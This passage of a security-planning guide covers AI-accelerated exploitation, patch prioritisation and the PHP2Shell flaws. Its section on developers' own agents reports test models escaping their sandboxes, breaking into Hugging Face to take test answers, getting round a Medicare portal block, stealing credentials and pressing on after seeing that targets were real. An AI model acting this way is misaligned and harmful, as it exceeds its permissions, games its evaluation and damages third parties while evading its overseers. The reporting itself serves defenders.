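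The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 organisations, new high-severity and critical CVEs were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing's credits had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found much the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a data-transfer library that many people had already scanned with AI tools, and raised four false alarms. curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in discovery lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

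For an organisation assessing its own exposure, attackers' ability to exploit flaws matters more than their ability to find them. Attackers could already get help finding flaws before April 2026, but they can now turn a flaw into a working attack more easily. This weakens a common reason for leaving flaws unfixed, which is that they would be too hard to exploit.

Later results make the charge of hype harder to defend. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest cybersecurity risk rating and one it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also scored 100% on the Chrome benchmark. In case Astra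 had seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones, and while working on them Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Irregular, an outside security company that tests models for AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI measured these abilities with the access it gives to vetted defenders, which ordinary customers don't get. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker may still get some of that help, but will have less trouble with an open-weight model.

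### How long an organisation has after disclosure

The Zero Day Clock is a public website that tracks the time to exploit for each CVE with a known exploit and summarises the results by year. The figures in circulation for 2026 are about 9 hours, 20 hours and "under a day". The first two may differ because they were copied on different dates, as the underlying data grows when new cases come in. "Under a day" is consistent with both.

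The average time from disclosure to exploitation can differ greatly depending on whether it is a median or a mean. Suppose attackers exploited five flaws 0 hours, 6 hours, 20 hours, 10 days and 200 days after disclosure. The median is 20 hours, but the mean is about 42 days. The result also depends on whether published exploit code counts as exploitation or only observed attacks do.

The most recent year's time to exploit always looks shorter than it will eventually be. Attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018, and each late case lengthens that year's figure, whereas a flaw from the summer of 2026 can only be in the data if someone exploited it within months. In the example, anyone who calculated the median after one week would have only the first three cases and would get 6 hours. Time to exploit has fallen since 2018, and experiments such as Xiao and colleagues' one-hour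 Firefox exploit help to explain why, but the published curve makes the fall look steeper than it is.

Time to exploit also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which are most CVEs. A figure of 20 hours means that a monthly patching cycle is far too slow for a CVE that attackers want to use, not that they will use any given CVE within a day. The Cloud Security Alliance briefing emphasizes the shrinking interval but adds that damage has not risen in proportion. An attacker with a working exploit still has to use it to get money or secrets. During the PHP emergency of October 2026, for example, attackers quickly broke into a researcher's decoy servers, but several days later nobody had reported mass exploitation.

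### Attacks that people have run with AI

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. It was highly confident that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the following ten days it closed accounts and warned the affected organisations.

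The percentages come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them against the transcripts. Still, the case shows that a capable group will use a model to carry out most of an intrusion, and this group did so more than six months before Mythos Preview existed.

In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team described a less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries over about five weeks. The attackers got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login step, not through a flaw in the firewalls' software. They moved on when a target was well defended.

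The spies and the criminals both used AI mainly as labour. This matters when interpreting the test results, because most organisations are more likely to face an attacker who tries ordinary weaknesses on hundreds of companies at once than one who uses a new zero-day against them.

### When developers' own agents break in

In 2026, AI agents also entered the systems of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The first publicly known case was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company disclosed that it had caught and contained an autonomous agent in its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

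Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. It had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The models left the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies spoke. A week later OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners.

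The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

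One company lost login credentials, and a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one at a security company whose credentials it took. The third company was one of roughly 9,000 targets that a model scanned. None of this required advanced exploits, and the ways in included weak passwords and unprotected services. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July, but could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything.

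The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that a system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns that three uncontrolled cases prove little.

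The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests from the same outside partner. However, a faulty test environment does not explain every incident. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately connected it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that the model was again running without its cyber safeguards.

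The Australian case began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. A statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information, and the agent got round the block. It read internal file names and aggregate statistics and, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, wrote files to an internal server. The government believes that no personal data was involved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government also checked three other health and crime-statistics sites the agent had visited, and judged that contact to be normal.

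OpenAI found the incident on 11 August, during the review after the Hugging Face affair. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the event, through a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and how OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI said it spent the time after discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law.

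The known damage was small in most of these cases, and the deputy prime minister called the Australian impact "relatively minor". For planning, the delays are more worrying. Hugging Face caught its intruder itself, but the others learned from the developer weeks or months later. These cases also partly fill the gap in AISI's tests, since at Hugging Face the models got through a real company's defences before its staff stopped them.

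### Turning the evidence into scenarios

A few people who know the business and its systems can do this in one meeting.

1. List what an outsider could gain from the organisation, such as a ransom, customer records, designs, or a way into its customers' networks.
2. For each gain, name the likely attacker and the model that person can get. Anyone can use an open-weight model. Only attackers with a lot of money or a government behind them should get the newest capabilities in the plan.
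3. Choose a starting point, for example an internet-facing server, a stolen staff password or a supplier's connection.
4. Follow the attack through the organisation's real network, and mark each step as seen in a real attack, shown only in tests, or guessed. Drop any scenario that consists mostly of guesses.
5. Finish with a loss that directors will understand, such as nine days without deliveries, and hand the result to whoever keeps the risk register.

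For example, a food manufacturer with 800 staff, one factory and an online ordering site should start with a scenario in which a criminal uses an open-weight model to try stolen passwords and newly published flaws on thousands of companies. Each part of this scenario has happened. The company should assume that an attack on its ordering site may come at any hour, within a day of a flaw's disclosure.

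In the second scenario, the same criminal already has access to an office computer. The main evidence here comes from AISI's cyber ranges, so the team should compare its own network with them and check whether the office network connects to the production line. If it does, the attack ends with the factory stopped, and the company should assume that the whole attack could run overnight without a person directing it.

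In the third case, someone's research agent gets into the ordering system by accident. The damage is probably light, but the company may not find out until a stranger emails three months later, and it will then have to work out what the agent accessed or changed.

A fourth scenario, in which a state-backed group exploits a zero-day, is hard to justify for the food manufacturer, which can leave it out and spend the time on the ordering site. A defence supplier, a telecoms operator or a firm whose software runs on other companies' machines should rank it near the top, because Astra's results show that such an attack is now easier to prepare and the 2025 espionage campaign shows who might attempt one.

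## Taking stock of systems, authority and staff

To act on its scenarios, a team has to know which machines the company runs, which of them outsiders can reach, who may change them and how long a change takes. In most companies, this information is scattered across the IT department, the factory, the purchasing office and several suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance begins the practical part of its briefing with ten questions for gathering it. A CISO will get better answers from the engineers who install updates than from their managers, who tend to describe the policy.

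### The ten questions

Three of the questions are about permission. The Cloud Security Alliance asks what the company's actual stance on AI is (allowed, tolerated, restricted or unknown), whether staff can use coding agents today, and whether they can contribute to open-source projects without legal doubt. "Unknown" is the worst stance, because staff are probably using AI anyway and nobody has a list of the tools. The open-source question matters because an engineer who has fixed a flaw in a shared library may need a lawyer's permission to send the fix to the project. If that takes a month, the company has to maintain its own altered copy in the meantime.

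Two questions concern how software reaches live systems. Does the company control which code, packages and agent add-ons come in, including the MCP servers that connect AI agents to other software? Must code changes pass a security check before they go live? If the answer to both is no, a developer can install a tampered package and have it running in customer-facing systems the same day.

The next three questions are about authority: whether the security team can change things or only advise, whether executives have a working definition of urgency, and what the fastest security-driven production change of the past year was. For the last, the alliance wants a real example. Suppose a company's fastest such change took eleven days, with one spent finding the affected servers, seven waiting for the change meeting, two testing and one installing. A better scanner would save a day at most, while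 approving urgent changes outside the meeting would save a week. If nobody can think of an example, the company doesn't know whether it can make urgent changes quickly.

A company with no security check can also report a very fast change, so the CISO should read those two answers together. The alliance acknowledges that some of its recommendations conflict. For most companies the sensible compromise is an emergency route that keeps one check, such as a second engineer's approval, and includes a tested way to reverse the change.

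The remaining two questions are whether the company keeps a current list of its "crown jewels" (the few systems it could not do without) and what they depend on, and whether it knows how to get its suppliers to prioritise urgent work. Without the list, engineers patch in the order their scanner reports problems. A company that has no supplier contact has to wait in the general support queue.

All ten questions assume that the company can act on the answers. The reviewer cablepull objects in *Draft review comments* that many firms leave patching and monitoring to an outside provider and employ a part-time security adviser with no power to order anything. These firms need to ask whether the contract sets times for emergency patching, log access and containment, whether the provider can make an urgent change within hours, and what happens if it can't. The criticism is fair, and a CISO in that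 position should put these questions ahead of the alliance's ten.

### Building the inventory

New Zealand's NCSC advises defenders to identify all their systems, work out which are accessible from the internet, and then decide whether those need to be. The alliance starts with the critical internet-facing systems and builds towards full coverage over 45 days. This order suits a team that is short of time, because an outside attacker starts with the same systems.

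An inventory is quick to start. As Anthropic points out, public search services scan the whole internet, and a team can query one for its own addresses and domains to see what an attacker would see. Any system that turns up there but is missing from the IT department's list, such as a test server left over from a finished project, has probably gone unpatched because people forgot about it. The team can then use cloud providers' inventory tools to add hosted systems, and finish with the machines behind the firewall, starting with the most critical ones.

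Each entry in the inventory should record the system's name, its owner, the business service that depends on it, and who supplies its fixes. The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows why the supplier matters. It involved two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell on Legacy Linux* (Dmytro, 2026), a guide for the hosting company ITLDC, told administrators to find out who had supplied their copy of PHP before doing anything else. It might have come with the operating system, from an independent package repository, or inside a control panel or appliance. Updating the main copy does not fix a copy embedded in another product, and mixing packages from different suppliers can break the server.

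Nearly a week after the disclosure, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services still on vulnerable versions and 11.2 million on fixed ones, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Over 60 million more showed no version number. Patching surged for two days and then fell off sharply, probably because the remaining machines had no attentive owner or no easy update. Some of the 32.5 million were safe, because Linux distributions often fix a flaw without changing the version number. A team that checks only version numbers will therefore flag some of its own patched servers as vulnerable and waste hours on them.

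A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program. With SBOMs on file, a team can search all its products for a flawed library in minutes instead of writing to every vendor. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, calls the SBOM a valuable foundation but says companies also need continuous evaluation. An SBOM describes one version of a product, so it goes out of date with the next release, and it does not show whether an attacker can reach a flawed component.

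**Suppliers.** Anthropic advises asking vendors how they are preparing for faster exploitation and whether they scan their own code. The UK's NCSC also wants larger organisations to seek assurance from open-source suppliers, Computer Weekly reported. Only 6% of British businesses have assessed the risks in their wider supply chain, according to a government survey cited by Black Kite. Some suppliers can offer little assurance. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and its maintainers had known about the problem behind a PHP vulnerability for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). A questionnaire will not make such a small team faster, so for components like this it is more useful to record who else could provide a fix, such as the Linux distributor.

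Outside IT providers belong in the inventory too. Their remote-management tools and administrator accounts often reach every machine a customer owns, so cablepull advises companies to list them as part of their own attack surface.

**Unapproved AI tools.** Staff who are not developers now use coding agents, and some build small applications that the IT department has never seen. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance published with Oasis Security in January 2026, 78% of organisations had no policy for creating AI identities, the accounts under which agents work. The team needs a list of the tools in use, showing who uses each one, which account it runs under, and what it can read and change. An amnesty will find more tools than a ban, since people hide forbidden ones. The alliance wants companies to require security staff to use agents from the first week but allows 45 days for defending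 those agents, so the team should make the list before the requirement takes effect.

**Systems that cannot be patched.** Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations must replace out-of-support technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. That can take years. Until then, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises compensating controls and closer monitoring. The inventory should record why each such system can't take updates, what isolates it, and when it will be retired, because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent without an end date.

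An inventory usually fails because the team treats it as finished while developers start new servers every day. ISACA wants companies to replace occasional scans with continuous exposure management. A small company can come close by repeating the outside search every week and counting the systems missing from its inventory. If the count keeps rising, people are putting systems online without telling anyone, and the company should refuse to give a new system a public address until it is in the inventory and has an owner.

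### The risk register

A risk register is a table that lists what could go wrong, how serious each risk is and who is dealing with it. The alliance supplies a draft with 13 rows, rated Critical, High or Medium and sorted into four types that each need a different response.

| Type | The alliance's definition, in brief | Rows | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | What outside attackers can do | 1: faster exploitation | Raise the attacker's costs, since no control will remove the threat |
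| Vulnerability | A weakness inside the organisation that someone could exploit | 4: unmanaged AI agents, incomplete inventory, code shipped without security review, flat networks | Fix it, then check the fix |
| Capability gap | A defensive function that is missing or too weak | 4: too little AI automation, slow detection and response, immature vulnerability management, late threat intelligence | Build the function, with staff and a budget |
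| Governance | An organisational failure that makes every other risk worse | 4: outdated risk models, slow approvals, legal exposure, confusion caused by hype | Get a decision from someone senior |

"Vulnerability" here includes weaknesses other than software flaws, such as a poorly segmented network. Sorting the rows by type prevents the common mistake of buying a product to solve a governance problem. If the lawyers take four months to approve every new tool, a newly purchased one will face the same delay.

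The draft has no column for an owner or a deadline, and its descriptions have to fit every company. The food manufacturer from the threat scenarios might rewrite the row on incomplete inventories like this:

| Field | The alliance's row | The manufacturer's row |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Unknown assets, code, dependencies and AI agents | Three internet-facing systems missing from IT's list: a test copy of the ordering site, a contractor's remote-access page for the packing line, and an old marketing site |
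| Type | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| Severity | High | Critical until the packing-line page is off the internet, then High |
| Owner | None | Head of IT operations |
| Action | Inventory and reduce the attack surface | Switch off the test copy and the marketing site, take the remote-access page off the internet, then search for more |
| Deadline | 45 days for a full inventory, 90 days for the whole action | Today for the two sites, Friday for the packing line, then 45 and 90 days |
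| Proof | None | Two outside searches, a month apart, find nothing that is missing from the list |

The manufacturer raised the severity because the contractor's page offers a short route to one of the company's scenarios, a stopped factory. The head of IT operations owns the row because that person can switch servers off, whereas a security analyst could only send reminders. The plant manager is responsible for the packing line, so both managers have to agree on the Friday deadline before it goes into the register. If the contractor needs the page for repairs, the plant can turn access on for each booked visit and off afterwards.

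Some of the alliance's timings can leave the company exposed before the fix is due. The alliance rates flat networks High, which it defines as significant exposure within 45 days, but allows six months to fix them. The manufacturer needs a stopgap in that row, such as blocking all traffic between the office and the production line except from two named machines.

The alliance's register rates 12 of its 13 rows Critical or High, and five of its 11 recommended actions are meant to begin "this week", even though the alliance remarks alongside its tenth question that if everything is a crisis, nothing is urgent. It labels both tables as drafts and concedes that the timetable may be unrealistic. A company that copies the ratings will have a register that doesn't help anyone choose what to do first. Allowing no more than three Critical rows at a time works better, because an executive who wants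 to add a fourth has to say which one it replaces.

### Authority to act

Anthropic regards a two-week approval cycle for production patches as a security risk in itself. It advises companies to decide in advance who can authorise an emergency patch, take a service offline, replace a credential or block a network path, and how fast. One page is enough to record these decisions. The manufacturer might let the duty engineer take the ordering site offline for up to four hours without asking anyone, but allow only the plant manager or a named deputy to stop the packing line. If a provider runs the system, the page also needs to include the name of someone there who has agreed to carry out the instruction.

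Faster changes will sometimes break things, so the alliance asks companies to reconsider how much downtime from urgent fixes they can accept. Directors have to decide this in advance, because if they punish an engineer whose emergency patch stopped orders for an hour, other engineers will wait for a meeting to approve urgent fixes.

The alliance proposes a standing group from security, legal and engineering to assess new threats and speed up the purchase of defences. It considers this group a precondition for its other actions, which would otherwise stall while waiting for approval. I would be wary of a group that only speeds things up, since vendors are currently rushing to sell a great many AI products.

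Five working days is a reasonable limit for the group to approve or reject a product. ISACA adds that before a company lets AI tools act on their own, it should decide what error rate it will accept, who is accountable, and when a person must step in.

This work depends on support from the top. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies ask leaders to understand their organisation's risk, readiness and accountability, put basic controls first, give their cyber leaders authority and resources, and stay engaged as the threat changes. The request for authority and resources is the easiest to check. A board has met it if it has signed the emergency page and set a sum the CISO can spend without asking, but not if it has only expressed support.

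The Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors wrote more pointed questions for directors. They ask which assumptions underlie the current risk assessments, whether frontier models could invalidate them, and whether the company is putting off repairs because a weakness seems minor. The last question matters more than it used to, because models can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack.

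### Staff and burnout

Anthropic's advice to plan for ten times as many findings is easier to grasp in hours. Suppose a team of four handles 30 findings a month that need a person's attention, and each takes three hours, for a total of 90 hours. Ten times as many findings would take 900 hours, but four people have only about 640 working hours a month. Hiring a fifth person would raise that to only about 800. If automation and better tickets cut the work to one hour per finding, the 300 findings would take a little under half of the four-person team's time.

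The alliance also concludes, without calculating it, that security teams cannot outwork machines. It still advises companies to ask for more people, and its 90-day plan for boards starts with moving existing staff, especially engineers, onto this work and hiring contractors. Engineers are a good choice because they can install fixes, while an extra analyst mostly creates more tickets for engineers. The CISO should also agree with management on what the team will stop doing, since borrowed staff still have their old jobs.

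The alliance treats burnout as a direct operational risk. Security staff face more reports, more code to protect and pressure to adopt AI tools that many worry will replace them. The alliance gives no figures for how many leave as a result, but its reasoning is sound. The expertise is scarce and takes years to acquire, so a company cannot quickly replace someone who resigns during a patch wave. The alliance recommends sustainable workloads, mental health support and efforts to keep experienced people.

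Yet none of the 13 rows in its register covers staffing. A company should add a fourteenth, classed as a capability gap and owned by the CISO, that lists every critical system only one person knows how to repair. At the manufacturer, that person might be the engineer who set up the packing-line network. The action would be for a colleague to make the next change to that network while the engineer watches, with a deadline before the engineer's next holiday.

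## Patching faster and handling more vulnerability reports

Many of the extra findings will reach the team as updates from suppliers. Each published patch shows attackers where the bug was, as in the FreeBSD example, and lets them test whether they have triggered it. An input that crashes the old version but not the new one has almost certainly hit the flaw the supplier fixed, so a model can try thousands of inputs and detect immediately when one works. Anthropic calls this kind of analysis mechanical and says models excel at it. Models are also very good at recognising systems that still lack a known fix.

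This makes the "patch wave" that the UK's NCSC expects a security problem as well as a staffing one. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, Ollie Whitehouse argues that the industry put short-term gains ahead of resilient products and left a backlog of flaws. He expects AI to cause a "forced correction", in which open-source projects, commercial vendors and online services have to fix old flaws. In an early sign of this, Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos, compared with 22 found by the previous Claude model.

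An update can fix many flaws at once, so the number of updates will rise more slowly than the number of flaws. A company whose browsers update automatically does no extra work to patch those 271 flaws. The NCSC therefore wants organisations to turn on automatic updates and to prefer hot patching, which changes software while it runs. Its policy is to "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, as Security Affairs reported.

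### What to fix first

The team should put the flaws it already knows about in this order:

1. Fix everything on KEV, starting with any system that someone can reach over a network.
2. Rank the rest by EPSS and fix everything above a chosen score.
3. Within each group, start with the flaws an attacker can reach.
4. Let automatic updates and regular upgrades deal with the remainder.
5. Keep an emergency route for new flaws that are too recent for KEV or EPSS to be a reliable guide.

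KEV comes before EPSS because EPSS scores can be badly wrong. In May 2026, a flaw in an add-on for Magento, an online-shop system, was already on KEV while EPSS gave it a 0.1% chance of exploitation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CVE-2026-45247* (2026). The flaw had just appeared in the catalogue, so there was probably little evidence for a score.

KEV can also be late. In early 2026, a Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware ESX, which runs virtual machines. Broadcom fixed it in July, but CISA didn't add it to KEV until 28 October, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026). NIST has proposed another measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates the chance that someone has already exploited a flaw. It may help fill the gap, but in June NIST was still asking security specialists to evaluate it.

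Anthropic does not suggest a threshold for EPSS, so each team has to choose one.

**Illustrative example.** Suppose the food manufacturer has 4,000 open CVEs. These numbers are invented.

| Group | Open CVEs | Average EPSS score | Expected number exploited in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| On KEV | 20 | Not needed | Attackers already exploit them |
| Score of 10% or more | 120 | 30% | 36 |
| Score from 1% to under 10% | 480 | 3% | 14.4 |
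| Score under 1% | 3,380 | 0.2% | 6.8 |
| All | 4,000 | | About 57, besides KEV |

Adding the probabilities in a group gives the expected number of its flaws that someone will exploit within 30 days. For the second row, that is 120 × 0.30 = 36. The addition works even if the flaws are related, although the actual number will then vary more from month to month. EPSS covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so the figure of 57 flaws does not mean 57 expected attacks on the manufacturer.

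With a threshold of 10%, the manufacturer fixes 120 flaws, or 3% of the queue, and covers 63% of the expected exploitation. Lowering the threshold to 1% adds 480 flaws and raises the coverage to 88%. If the staff can close 400 flaws a month, the KEV flaws and the first 120 together take about ten days, and the next 480 take more than another month. The manufacturer should start at 10% and lower the threshold when it has caught up.

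The order within those first 140 depends on reachability, which can mean that an outsider can connect to the machine or that the program runs the flawed part of a library. Anthropic recommends tools that check the second. A flaw that fails either test can wait but should stay on the list, because an intruder in the office network can reach machines that outsiders can't, and the program's next release may start using the flawed code.

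### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Each month the backlog changes by the number of new CVEs minus the number the company closes. Suppose the manufacturer gets 300 new CVEs a month and its staff close 400. The table shows what happens if the number of new CVEs rises tenfold, as Anthropic advises companies to expect.

| Situation | New CVEs a month | Closed by automation | Closed by staff | Backlog after 12 months |
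|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 300 | 0 | 400 | 2,800 |
| Tenfold, same staff | 3,000 | 0 | 400 | 35,200 |
| Tenfold, twice the staff | 3,000 | 0 | 800 | 30,400 |
| Tenfold, nine in ten closed automatically | 3,000 | 2,700 | 400 | 2,800 |

Doubling the staff hardly helps. Automating nine fixes out of ten puts the manufacturer back where it started.

If the manufacturer fixed only the flaws that score 1% or more, the rest would pile up. If new reports have the same mix of scores as the old ones, 2,535 a month will score below 1%, and after a year the backlog would hold 33,800 of them. With a 0.2% chance each, attackers would probably exploit about 68 within 30 days, more than would be expected from the whole original queue. An EPSS threshold is a good way to decide what to fix first, but a company also needs regular upgrades that clear the low-scoring flaws in bulk.

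CISA's analysis suggests that most vulnerabilities can wait for a system upgrade. At one large federal agency, 1% needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

Someone still has to read vulnerability reports before the flaws can be fixed. The PHP Group has published 15 CVEs since July 2026 and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. Anthropic suggests using a model to remove duplicates, estimate which of the company's systems are affected and draft the repair tickets. If a report includes a working demonstration of the flaw, the model can also test whether a patch stops it. Companies that receive reports about their own products should use their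 security contact page to ask for such demonstrations.

A company can also reduce the number of updates it needs. Many programs contain several libraries that do the same job, and Anthropic estimates that using a model to find the overlaps takes an hour. Anthropic also suggests having a model rewrite small, unmaintained libraries. Teams should do this sparingly, because nobody outside the company will look for flaws in the replacement.

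### Deadlines

On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two older sets of patching rules for US federal civilian agencies. Agencies now consider whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them partial or total control. If a flaw meets all the criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must do a "forensic triage", a check for signs that someone has already used it. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines.

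| Who set the deadline | Which flaws | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anything on KEV | Immediately |
| Anthropic | Internet-facing applications, once an exploit is available | 24 hours |
| Anthropic | Other flaws in internet-facing applications | Days |
| CISA | Flaws that meet all of the directive's criteria | 3 days, plus forensic triage |
| UK NCSC, 2024 guidance | Internet-facing services and software | 5 days |
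| UK NCSC, 2024 guidance | Operating systems and applications | 1 week |

The British figures, which The Stack reported, are for routine updates, and the NCSC has since revised its guidance. Unit 42 sets no deadlines for patching.

Anthropic's 24 hours start when an exploit becomes available. CISA's three days usually start when the agency adds the flaw to KEV, which can be after the first attacks. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, notes that the directive's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before the KEV listing or flaws with no patch. It calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns other companies against treating them as a schedule for everyone.

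Most organisations are far from meeting either deadline. Verizon found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and that the median fix took 43 days. A company at that level should first apply the 24-hour deadline to its internet-facing systems, where it will do the most good.

Automatic deployment makes such deadlines possible. Anthropic recommends automating updates, including restarts, wherever the company can accept the risk of an outage. Updating in stages limits the damage from a bad update. The manufacturer could update 20 office computers, check after an hour that they still work, and then update the rest. It could do the same with the servers behind its ordering site if it has a tested way to restore the old version. Updates to the packing line should wait for a planned stop unless an attack is likely, because a failed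 update could halt production or injure someone.

### When waiting is safer

Automatic updating also carries a risk. An attacker who takes over the account of a popular open-source package's maintainer can publish a poisoned version, and every company that installs new releases immediately will run it. Other users often discover the tampering, so a company that waits a few days gives them time to find it. But if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are exploiting, the company stays exposed during this cooling-off period.

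Unit 42 tells companies to assume that open-source components are compromised. It recommends "cool-down repositories", central stores where new packages are held and scanned before they reach live systems, but doesn't specify how long to hold them. Anthropic treats delay as the main risk in patching. It relies on other measures against tampering, such as scoring each open-source project's security practices and securing the process that turns source code into finished software. The Cloud Security Alliance's ten questions cover both control over incoming packages and the speed of urgent changes.

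Most of the disagreement disappears if a company uses different rules for different updates:

| Update | Rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New version of an open-source package with no security fix | Wait a week | The company loses only new features |
| Fix for a flaw that attackers can reach and have an exploit for | Install the same day, after one check | Attack is likelier than a poisoned release |
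| Fix for a flaw with no known exploit, on a system outsiders can't reach | Wait a week, then install automatically | Neither risk is urgent |
| Operating system or browser update from the vendor's own service | Install automatically, in stages | Poisoning is harder, and stages catch faults |

The week is a starting point that a company can adjust. For the same-day check, an engineer confirms that the package comes from the project's official source and that its changes match the published description of the fix. A Linux distributor's version is often easier to check because it usually changes only the few lines needed for the fix.

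The cool-down store needs an override, and someone on duty must have the authority to use it. Otherwise the store will delay emergency patches too.

### PHP2Shell

OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains how two flaws in PHP can, under certain conditions, let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. The first involves the cleanup PHP does when it abandons a web request that uses too much memory. An attacker can trigger this cleanup while PHP is still preparing the request, for example by uploading a file of a carefully chosen size, so the cleanup works on half-finished data. The second flaw leaves remnants of one request where the next can read them.

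One of PHP's developers noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, after an outside audit. At the time, nobody had shown how to attack it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the team couldn't agree on one. On 11 August 2026, Ryan Austin of the security company Calif reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that Austin used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security researchers. A consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said a person still decided where to look.

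PHP planned to release the fix on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, CVE numbers began to circulate online, along with the wrong release time and severity score. A consultant who had posted them on a forum later apologised, saying nobody had told him they were secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. PHP brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working.

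Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that the first tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet by 03:59 UTC on 21 October, ten hours before the fix came out. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software images, published corrected images more than six hours early. This let its customers patch sooner but also gave attackers a fix to study. About a third of the scanning traffic that Fastly recorded up to midday on 22 October was labelled defensive by its senders, so counts of "attacks" from those days are too high.

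The UK's NCSC advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took some of their sites offline. The Australian Signals Directorate took down its site, which carried its guidance on the flaws. Companies should keep a copy of their emergency instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems they might have to switch off.

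Cloudflare counted hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of the announcement, and later millions, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Very few succeeded, because an attacker needs to know how the target's build of PHP arranges its memory, and builds differ between websites. CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*.

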